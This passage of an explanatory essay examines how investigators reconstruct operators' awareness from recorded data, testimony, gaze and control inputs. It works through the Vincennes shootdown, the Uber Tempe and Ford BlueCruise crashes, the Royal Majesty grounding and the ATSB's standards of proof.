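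Air traffic investigators in Atlanta use recorded data in a similar way. When aircraft come too close, the investigators take the controller off duty, get a statement and review a reconstruction that looks much like the controller's original display. Mark Rodgers and colleagues, also in Garland and Endsley, analysed 85 of these cases. The investigators had judged the controller unaware of the developing error in 62 cases and aware of it in the other 23.

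Those figures are weaker evidence about memory than they seem, because the replay showed investigators the traffic accurately but left them to infer what the controller knew. They typically judged a controller unaware if no instruction to separate the aircraft came in time, and aware if the controller had actively tried to separate them, however badly. A controller who saw the conflict but overestimated the time left would probably have counted as unaware. It is best to take the controller's statement before showing the replay, so that there is at least one account the replay cannot have altered.

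### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members said that the aircraft had been descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that it had been climbing the whole time.

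Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes reviews by General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, who disagreed on some points.

The evidence for the climb is very strong. The ship's radar showed the aircraft rising steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. The altitude the airliner transmitted also rose steadily, reaching 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. The head of the team that analysed the tapes said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with.

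The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed information about aircraft over the ship's internal voice circuit. He testified that he spoke at every opening on the circuit because he was afraid his superiors would forget the aircraft because of the gunboats. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The senior air-warfare officer passed the coordinator's reports to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking them. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large screens could not show altitude in real time.

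Interviews began aboard the ships three days after the shootdown. Fogarty's team placed the testimony on a timeline taken from the tapes and compared it with the data available on the operators' consoles. When the testimony and the data conflicted, Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearings had closed. They were to assess whether the pressure of events had affected what the crew perceived and reported.

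Their report suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected or misread data that did not fit. Crist thought the most reasonable explanation was scenario fulfillment combined with fatigue and stress. Scenario fulfillment is plausible, but it could explain almost any mistake that made the aircraft seem more threatening, and the tapes cannot confirm it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, based on leaks from the inquiry, reported more simply that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data.

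The crew had a real cue for the F-14, because their equipment had briefly picked up an identification code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had to move the range setting by hand to keep following the airliner, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. If so, he saw the code correctly but attached it to the wrong aircraft.

Some later analyses suggest that the same thing happened with the altitude. The ship's computers had changed the airliner's track number, the label used to call up its data, and had given the old number to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would have read out that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. Crist argued that the coordinator could not have been reading from his console because it would have shown a climb, which assumes that he had the airliner selected.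 Crist also wrote that a glance at the senior air-warfare officer's console would have revealed the climb. This is less certain because investigators could not extract the data from the display system that officer was using.

Three other people on watch supported the coordinator's account. Crowe noted that they might not have reached their conclusion independently. If they had only heard the coordinator on the circuit, their accounts were good evidence of what he reported but did not help establish the altitude.

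The crew also had a motive to remember a descent, because it would make the decision to fire easier to defend. There is fairly good evidence that they were sincere. The inquiry accepted that the coordinator had reported a falling altitude before the ship fired, and the ship's own report after the engagement also described a descent, contradicting the tapes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Crew members who testified after that already had an official account they could agree with.

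Their testimony was weaker on timing. Crowe placed the first report of a descent when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away. The coordinator recalled making reports at 11 miles, possibly 10, and at 9. The airliner was covering a mile roughly every ten seconds and, by the inquiry's account, only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report and the decision to fire. If the coordinator was recalling that first report, an error of two or three miles would be enough to make it seem to come at about the same time as the decision rather than before it.

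The inquiry also could not settle how much the reports had influenced Rogers. He testified that altitude was one piece of information among many. Crowe thought the altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, partly because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Rogers could say he had heard that report, but he was in a poor position to know whether he would have fired without it.

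The tapes contradict the testimony about the aircraft's altitude, but together they help explain what the crew believed. The testimony and the reports made at the time show that the coordinator thought the aircraft was descending, and the tapes show that he could not have got this from a correct reading of the airliner's altitude. Investigators therefore had to look for another source, such as a misreading or data from a different aircraft. The senior air-warfare officer said that he had relied on colleagues he trusted and had "no reason to doubt them."

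## What video, gaze and control inputs show about attention

The Vincennes investigators knew what data the ship's computers had received but had no record of where the crew were looking. Some vehicles now carry a camera facing the driver. One such camera filmed the operator of an Uber test vehicle in the minutes before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's automated system, which was still in development, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. A single operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later charged the operator over the death. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had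 the driving system's logs, video of the road and of the operator, a log of everything the operator did on the car's tablet, and records from her video-streaming account.

### Two timelines

The SUV's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to work out her direction. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It did not place her squarely in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

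By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the software's limit of 0.71 g (about seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity). Uber was worried about false alarms, so in such an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within the limit still could not prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber disabled Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the test system was driving.

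The NTSB set these events against the video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between unknown object and vehicle | Looking down |
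| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, still outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the SUV's path; one-second hold on braking begins, with no alert | Looking down, or just looking up |
| About 1 | Braking still on hold | Looks at the road |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alert sounds | Looking at the road |
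| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The operator looked up most of a second before the alert sounded, so the alert did not make her look up. It probably did not make her steer either, because she turned the wheel only 0.18 seconds after it sounded, which is faster than people normally react to a sound. Her eyes had returned to the road about a second before she steered, so the most likely explanation is that she saw the pedestrian and tried to swerve. If so, she perceived the hazard (level 1), but far too late to use the information.

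If the software had sounded an alert at the start of the one-second hold, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds to look up, grasp the problem and brake. She might have slowed the car a little, but she could not have stopped it, which limits how much the missing alert matters in judging her. The hold did more harm by delaying the car's own brakes.

### What the operator was looking at

The SUV was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads that evening. The operator spent 34% of that time, nearly eleven minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In about the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

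She told NTSB investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet. Operators used the tablet to flag unusual events, so this was a reasonable thing for her to be doing. The records contradict most of it:

- The video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console, below the tablet.
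- The tablet log shows that she last touched it about 19 minutes before the crash, and that it displayed nothing after that which needed a response.
- The streaming company's records show her account playing a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

Each record is incomplete. The phone on the console was out of the camera's view, so the video shows the direction of the operator's gaze but not what she was looking at. The tablet log would not show whether she was looking at the route map without touching the screen. The streaming records show that a show was playing, but she could have been listening without watching. Together, the records are strong evidence that she was watching the show, because the innocent explanation for each one conflicts with another record. For instance, if she had been reading the tablet, her gaze should have stopped higher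 up.

What the operator was watching matters a good deal for blame, but it made hardly any difference to what she knew about the road. She would have missed the pedestrian just the same if she had spent five seconds reading the tablet.

The NTSB called the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her conduct can be judged against Uber's rules, which required operators to watch the road, hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and leave their phones alone. There is very good evidence that she fell short of this standard, but weaker evidence about why. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, so she may well have come to trust the system, but a camera would record the same glances from a bored operator.

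### How much time an attentive operator needed

To say that the operator's inattention caused the crash, investigators have to show that an attentive person could have prevented it. They can estimate this from the SUV's speed and brakes.

At first detection the SUV was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second. Police tests found that it could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, or 9.0 metres per second squared. Suppose an operator takes 1.5 seconds between recognizing the pedestrian and braking:

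- Distance covered while reacting: 19.8 × 1.5 = 29.7 metres
- Distance covered while braking: 19.8² ÷ (2 × 9.0) = 21.8 metres
- Total: about 51 metres

The SUV was travelling at 19.8 metres per second, so it was 51 metres from the point of impact about 2.6 seconds before impact. An operator who recognized the danger by then could have stopped in time. The reaction time is the least certain number in this calculation. If it was 2.5 seconds, the operator would have needed 71 metres to stop, and would have had to recognize the danger 3.6 seconds before impact.

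It is harder to establish whether anyone could have seen the pedestrian that early. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. In the video from both forward-facing cameras, she appears only about two seconds before impact, and her shoes are visible first. If the operator could see no better than the cameras, then even if she had been watching the road, she would have braked for about half a second and hit the pedestrian at roughly 33 mph instead of 39.

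However, the video is a poor guide to what a person could see. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found visibility considerably better than in the recording. Four days after the crash, police put an officer of similar height in dark clothes on the road with a bicycle, and another officer drove the same SUV towards the spot. The officer driving could make out the figure from 637 feet, a distance the SUV had covered in about ten seconds on the night of the crash. The test was biased towards finding the crash avoidable, because that officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be standing there.

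The curve in the road narrows the range. At 5.6 seconds before impact the SUV was still finishing the curve, where drivers tend to keep their eyes on their own lane, and the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed the pedestrian then. The SUV reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when she had just entered the lane next to the SUV's and would have been within a driver's normal field of view. With a 1.5-second reaction time, that leaves a little over a second to notice her.

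The NTSB's own estimate, that a driver leaving the curve had 1.9 seconds to start braking, was slightly too strict. The NTSB apparently took the time left before impact and subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes. But this calculation assumes that the SUV keeps its speed until impact, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The SUV was 243 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop, so the driver could have waited more than 2.5 seconds before braking. The correction strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

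The SUV also didn't need to stop completely, because the pedestrian was walking out of its path. Volvo simulated how its standard automatic braking would have responded, with 20 variations in how she walked. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the 20 runs the SUV slowed enough for her to get across. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result, but the conclusion that slowing down would have helped is sound.

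However, the estimates treat the operator as a driver, who brakes on seeing a pedestrian in the road. Someone supervising an automated car has to see the pedestrian and also decide that the car is not going to brake for her. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have spent some of that spare second waiting for the car to slow down.

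### Looking without seeing

The operator's eyes were off the road for five of the last six seconds, so it is safe to conclude that she did not see the pedestrian during those five. If the video had shown her facing the road throughout, it would have been much weaker evidence that she did see the pedestrian.

People often fail to notice things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a film of a ball game and count the passes. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players.

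Experts, too, can miss something they look straight at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla many times the size of a nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

In *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving* (2003), David Strayer, Frank Drews and William Johnston had people drive a simulator past billboards, sometimes while talking on a hands-free phone. Drivers who had been on the phone later recognized fewer of the billboards, even when the researchers counted only the ones they had looked at directly.

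The failure rates from the radiologist and billboard experiments can't be applied to drivers looking at a pedestrian in the road. The radiologists weren't asked to look for gorillas, and drivers can safely ignore billboards, but watching for pedestrians is part of driving. The billboard test also depended on memory, so some drivers may have seen a sign and then forgotten it. Still, the experiments show that a person can look at an object without becoming aware of it. A gaze record is therefore more useful for ruling out that someone perceived an object than for establishing that they did.

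Gaze data also can't fully rule out that a person saw something. People can pick up movement at the edge of their vision, though they are unlikely to notice a dark figure at night this way. They may also have seen something before they looked away. In Tempe, the pedestrian was already about 10 feet from the kerb when the radar detected her, less than half a second after the operator looked down. She must have stepped into the road before the operator looked down, so the operator could in principle have glimpsed her from the curve. Nothing suggests that the operator did, but the gaze record cannot exclude it.

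### When the car rates its driver's attention

Investigators had to review the Tempe video manually. Some newer cars automatically assess the driver's attention and store the result. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while it steers and controls the speed, as long as they keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks their eyes and head.

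In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. Neither driver braked or steered. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that in both cases the monitoring system rated the driver attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

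The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In those five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, where the directions would have been, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. His three glances at the road lasted 0.4 seconds at most. The system still rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, because Ford counted a driver as distracted only after more than five seconds of looking away without a break. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the clock. Under that rule, the Tempe operator's last look down would have triggered a warning at about the moment she looked up.

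The stored rating was therefore useless as evidence of attention, but the gaze data behind it help in assessing both the driver's attention and his statements. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The first statement fits the gaze data well, since his last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds and came just before impact. His claim to Ford does not fit the data, although he may have believed it, since a person who keeps looking up can easily feel that he is keeping watch.

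Such short glances were particularly unsuited to detecting this hazard. The NTSB thought the main sign that the car ahead had stopped was looming, the way an object seems to grow as one approaches it. A driver has to watch for a while to see that. Someone who looks up for a fifth of a second may see the car but assume it is moving like everything else on a quiet highway. They would have perceived the car correctly but misunderstood what it was doing, which is a failure of comprehension (level 2). The recordings cannot be used to tell this apart from not seeing the car at all.

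In Philadelphia the monitoring system recorded, with high confidence, that the driver's gaze was on the road for all five seconds. The one photograph it stored, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open. Her left hand is near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object with a straight lower edge. The system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object held in the same line of sight.

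The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted, likely by her phone, which is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. Her phone records show several very short calls in the hour before the crash, the last about nine minutes before it. Police could not download the phone's data, which might have shown whether she was using it. She had also been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired, and a second test found cannabis. A drunk driver staring at the road could have produced the same gaze data as a driver reading a phone. The NTSB named both impairment and distraction in its probable cause and did not try to say how much each contributed.

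It is also uncertain how early an attentive driver would have seen the stopped cars in Philadelphia. The Ford's forward camera shows only distant lights or reflectors two seconds before impact, and a car about 100 feet ahead one second later. These images measure just 120 by 160 pixels, so they are an even worse guide to human vision than the Tempe video. Other drivers are better evidence, because two of them did notice the hazard. One had swerved around the stopped cars shortly before, but lost control and hit a barrier. Another, passing in the next lane, noticed a stopped car with its hazard lights flashing.

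The NTSB asked Ford to make its system add up short distractions over time and recognize when a driver is looking at an object held in the line of sight. It also wanted regulators to require cars with this kind of automation to record what the automation was doing in a crash. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved images of the road saved nothing, possibly because it lost power. In a CNN story carried by KTVZ, Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the monitoring system worked as Ford designed it.

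### Hands on the wheel

Other cars have used a sensor that measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, to judge whether the driver is engaged. The car warns the driver if the sensor detects no torque for some time. Torque is less direct evidence of awareness than gaze is. A driver can rest both hands lightly on the wheel and apply no measurable torque, or tug at it with one hand while reading a phone in the other.

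On 23 March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot drifted out of its lane in Mountain View, California. It entered the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. According to the NTSB's preliminary report that June, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, but not in the last six.

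The six seconds without detected steering torque may mean that the driver had let go of the wheel, or only that he was holding it gently. His failure to brake or steer away is better evidence about his attention, because a driver who saw the car heading for a barrier would have done one or the other. It suggests that he was unaware of the danger in the final seconds, but it does not explain why. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes his lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, likely by a game on his phone. A torque sensor could not have detected that distraction. The report also attributes his inattention partly to the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver.

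The driver was touching the wheel with some force for 34 seconds of the last minute, but this doesn't show whether he was paying attention either, because he could have been playing the game for the whole minute.

### A foot on the accelerator

Pedal data look more decisive because they record something a driver did, not something the driver failed to do. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) quotes the NTSB's finding that he had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, but "manually overrode" it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it hit the house.

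Tesla had made the same point within days of the crash. Pearl (2026), in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash*, quotes the company's head of AI, who also said the driver "manually overrode" the system. Tesla had an obvious interest in publicizing this, so the NTSB's confirmation is important. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, interprets the finding as a sign that the software was not at fault.

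There is good evidence that the driver overrode the software's control of the car's speed in the sense used in the car's log, which is that the pedal input took priority over the software. In ordinary speech, "overrode" also suggests that the driver decided to take over, and a pedal reading cannot show that. A driver who wanted to go faster could have pressed the accelerator to the floor, but so could one who mistook it for the brake and kept pressing as the car sped up, or one who had lost consciousness with a foot on the pedal.

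The driver's statement conflicts with the data less than it seems to, because he had turned the system on. He may have believed that it was still in control, much as Degani forgot, while pressing his gas pedal, that his cruise control was on. He may equally have known that he was driving and said otherwise to protect himself. Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July, which gave him a strong reason to blame the car, though he may have given his account before then.

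Other evidence could help separate these possibilities. Video of the driver might show whether he was conscious and where he was looking, and the pedal's position over time might show whether he pressed it suddenly or gradually. In mid-July 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the crash and had not determined its cause.

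## How investigators combine the evidence into an account of what the operator understood

A floored accelerator, a glance or a statement to the police can each fit several states of mind, so investigators have to combine such evidence into an account of what the person understood. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, proposed doing this in five steps:

1. Set out the events in order, in the words operators use for their own work.
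2. Divide the events into episodes.
3. Reconstruct what the system was doing in each episode and what data were available.
4. Work out the operators' goals, where their attention was and what knowledge they were using.
5. Describe the events again in psychological terms, and link each term to the evidence.

### Why the psychology comes last

Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher, warns against going straight from a fact to a label. In his example, an investigator finds that someone underestimated how fast a gap was closing, and writes that this shows a loss of situation awareness. Nobody can verify this conclusion, because the investigator gives no steps between the fact and the label. The label also doesn't explain the mistake if the mistake is the only evidence for the label.

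The method relies on the principle of local rationality, which Dekker traces to Herbert Simon: people's actions make sense to them, given what they know, want and attend to at the time. An investigator who finds an action baffling should therefore ask what made it seem reasonable. Dekker points out that bizarre behaviour seldom precedes accidents, and that most people involved were doing what they usually did, which had usually worked.

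The principle of local rationality is good advice on where to look, but it is weak as evidence. Dekker writes that what people do has to make sense to them, because otherwise they would not do it. No behaviour could count against the principle in this form, since cutting a corner or lying to a superior also makes sense to the person who does it. Investigators can use it as a reason to keep looking for an explanation, but not to conclude that an operator was careful or honest.

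### The Royal Majesty: events and episodes

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles west of where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is detailed enough to work through all five steps.

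For the first step, Dekker recommends looking for shifts in people's behaviour, actions they took to influence the system, and changes in the system itself, including those that automation made. He considers even words like "decision" and "diagnosis" too broad at this stage, because each covers a lot of behaviour. The table lists the main events on the Royal Majesty by episode. GPS is satellite navigation, Loran-C was an older system that used radio stations on land, and BA and BB were the first two buoys marking the shipping lanes to Boston.

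| Episode | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Departure, 9 June | 12:00 | Ship leaves the pier |
| | About 12:30 | Navigator compares GPS and Loran-C; they agree to within about a mile |
| | 12:52 | GPS loses its satellites for some minutes |
| Open sea | 13:11 | GPS loses its satellites for good |
| Chief officer's watch, 10 June | About 18:45 | Radar target appears about 7 miles away, off the port bow |
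| | About 19:20 | Target passes 1.5 miles to port; chief officer cannot see it in the glare |
| | About 19:30 | Chief officer tells the master that the ship has passed BA |
| Second officer's watch | Soon after 20:00 | Second officer switches the radar from a 12-mile to a 6-mile range |
| | From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights to port |
| | About 21:45 | Second officer tells the master he has seen BB; he has not |
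| | Soon after 22:10 | Lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead |
| | About 22:20 | Ship veers; second officer switches to manual steering |
| | 22:25 | Ship runs aground |

Dekker asks investigators to say where they begin and why, since every event has earlier causes. The loss of the satellite signal is a reasonable place to begin here, though an investigator could go back to February 1995, when the cruise line moved the GPS antenna. The signal had been gone for just over 33 hours. The NTSB wrote that the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours, but that is the length of the whole voyage.

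### What the officers had in front of them

In the third step, investigators establish what was actually happening and what the displays showed. On the Royal Majesty, the best evidence was the bell log, which automatically recorded the ship's course and speed from the GPS. After 13:11, it recorded courses alternating between 197° and 000° and a constant speed of 12.7 knots, although the ship was steering about 336°.

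Investigators found that the antenna cable had come away from its connection. Tests confirmed that a break like this switches the receiver to dead reckoning within two or three seconds. In this mode it estimates the ship's position from the last known position, the heading and the speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship off course at an average of about half a knot.

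The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. It displayed the letters SOL and DR, much smaller than the normal status information, on a screen about three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for this, so the console display did not change.

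Almost everything the officers could check agreed with the false position:

- They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS.
- The map on the radar screen used the same coordinates, and showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track.
- An alarm would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Both were now estimates based on the same compass and speed data, so they stayed practically identical.
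- The depth alarm never sounded because someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual three metres.
- The radar target appeared when and where the chief officer expected BA. It was probably a different buoy about 15 miles away.

Only the radar target was independent of the GPS, and it matched the GPS position by coincidence. The Loran-C in the chart room showed the correct position, and the radar would have shown Nantucket if the second officer had left it on the 12-mile range.

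### What they noticed and believed

In the fourth step, investigators try to establish which available data the operators could have observed and which they did observe. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen SOL or DR during their watches, though they knew what the letters meant. If they plotted every hour, as they said, they read the small screen a combined total of about thirty times after the signal failed. When three people miss the same letters that often, the most likely explanation is something they shared, such as the display or their habits.

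As a possible explanation, the NTSB suggested that the officers had learned to pay the letters little attention. On earlier trips the GPS signal had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes, which they called "chopping". The letters appeared each time, but the radar map also jumped around and the position alarm usually sounded, so the officers could recognize a failure without reading the letters. Dekker would call what they knew about the letters inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have but don't bring to mind when they need it.

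The officers had an interest in saying that they hadn't seen the letters, because ignoring a warning looks worse than missing it. Their behaviour partly supports their account. They used to switch the autopilot to another mode during chopping, but nobody did on this voyage. However, an officer who saw the letters and dismissed them would also have left the autopilot in the same mode.

The chief officer's belief that he had passed BA is well supported. The master had asked him about the buoy twice before the target appeared, so he was looking for it, and he found something in the right place. His testimony about his own attention is doubtful, because the reconstruction from step three contradicts it. He said he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00, and the Loran-C had put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. If he then passed a buoy 15 miles west-southwest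 of BA, a working Loran-C should have put the ship roughly 15 miles west-southwest of the GPS position. The Loran-C was correct when the ship ran aground, and investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

The second officer's beliefs are harder to establish. He admitted that he had not seen BB. He explained his false answer to the master by saying that the GPS had shown the ship on its planned track and that the radar had perhaps not picked up the buoy. He also said he had seen the buoys on earlier trips, both by eye and on radar, so he knew that not seeing one was unusual. The high red lights were on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the shipping lanes.

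He very probably believed that the ship was in the lanes, since he would hardly have kept steering towards a shoal otherwise. His answer and the course he held do not show how sure he was, because both would have been the same whether or not he had doubts. If he did have doubts, he may not have wanted to admit to the master that he had missed a buoy. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier, and the master's written instructions required officers to call him if they failed to sight a navigation mark on time.

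Investigators could not question the second officer further, though doing so might have helped. The grounding happened in international waters, so the NTSB could only take part in the US Coast Guard's inquiry and could not compel witnesses. After the hearing, the NTSB learned that a fishing boat had tried to radio a cruise ship at about 20:42, giving a position far from where the second officer thought he was. By then the cruise line had released the officer, and he was no longer available in the United States.

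### Adding the psychological terms

In the fifth step, investigators introduce concepts such as fixation or overreliance. Dekker includes them partly so that investigators can compare accidents across industries, which is difficult when one report describes events in terms of buoys and another in terms of runways.

The NTSB found that the chief officer and the second officer both showed a bias towards the automated map. The earlier steps support this finding much better for the second officer. Dekker describes people who keep to one interpretation while the evidence suggests the situation has changed. The second officer had a missing buoy, unexpected lights and discoloured water, and changed nothing. The chief officer had an ambiguous radar target that fitted his expectations, and he accepted it without confirming it. That was poor practice, but there is no evidence that he ignored signs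 of being off course.

The next table shows where each of the main conclusions enters the account.

| Conclusion | Step | Main evidence | What could have refuted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPS lost its satellites for good at 13:11 | 3 | The bell log and the loose cable | Sensible courses in the bell log after 13:11 |
| No officer took in the letters SOL and DR | 4 | Testimony; nobody reacted to them | A log entry, a change of position source or a remark to a colleague |
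| The chief officer thought he had passed BA | 4 | The radar target fitted; he told the master | Signs that he went on looking for the buoy |
| The second officer thought the ship was in the lanes | 4 | He held his course | A precaution such as slowing down or increasing the radar range |
| The officers stopped cross-checking because the GPS had been so reliable | 5 | Testimony that they thought it better than the other instruments | Evidence that they had never cross-checked, even when it was new |

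The last conclusion is the weakest, and the NTSB said only that the officers "may have believed" this after three and a half years of good service. The ship had been in service for only three years, and the second officer had been aboard for less than six weeks, too short a time to have learned to trust the GPS from its long record on this ship. The officers had also seen the GPS fail during chopping. A better-supported explanation is that they expected any failure to be obvious because earlier failures had been. The NTSB also made this point when it suggested that they were relying on the position alarm.

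It is also unclear how far the officers fell short of the rules. The company required them to check the ship's position at least every half hour, but did not say how or require them to compare the GPS with the Loran-C. Investigators who call the officers complacent for not making that comparison have to rely on general standards of good seamanship. The second officer did, however, break a written rule when he failed to report the missing buoy.

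Dekker calls any reconstruction of what an operator understood a fictional story, open to revision, and quotes David Woods's view that it deserves more confidence if it accounts for all the known facts. This test is useful but not decisive, because two different accounts of the second officer's state of mind can both meet it.

### How sure investigators need to be

Investigators weigh the evidence, try to eliminate rival explanations and judge whether what remains is probable enough, because they can't rerun an accident many times and calculate how often each result would occur by chance. A common standard is "more likely than not", which civil courts call the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence.

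Many investigators have worked without a stated standard of proof. In *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), which explains its own approach, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) said it knew of few safety agencies that had one. It cited a review of the NTSB, which found that the agency could mean different things by "probable" in different investigations and demanded more certainty in prominent ones.

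The ATSB defined "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66%, following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It thought a standard close to certainty would leave it with very few findings about organizations, while one just above 50% would allow too many weak ones. The figure can seem more precise than it is, since investigators can rarely calculate such a probability. The ATSB treated the boundaries as fuzzy and left the choice of words to judgment.

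For each key finding, ATSB investigators filled in a table of the evidence for and against, with comments on how good each item was. They also had to ask what evidence they would expect to see if the finding were true but had not seen. Two of the agency's rules are particularly useful for judging what someone believed:

- "The most likely explanation" is only a comparison. If three explanations have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first is the most likely and is still probably wrong.
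- A lack of evidence is not a low probability. If investigators can't tell, they should say so and not write "unlikely".

The ATSB applied the 66% standard to each link in a chain of causes. In its example, a shift roster probably caused fatigue, and fatigue probably caused a ship's first mate to make an error. If each link has a probability of 67%, the probability that the roster led to the error through fatigue could be as low as 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%. With a third such link, it could be as low as about 30%. The ATSB accepted this because its aim was to find problems worth fixing. The approach is less suitable for judging an individual, because readers can easily assume that the whole chain is probable when each link is.

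Australia's aviation regulator objected to the standard after the ATSB used it to investigate a fatal crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, in 2005. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that the head of a government review and a coroner both found most of the criticism unwarranted. The ATSB was still defending the link-by-link approach at a Senate inquiry in 2012–13, according to the Parliament of Australia.

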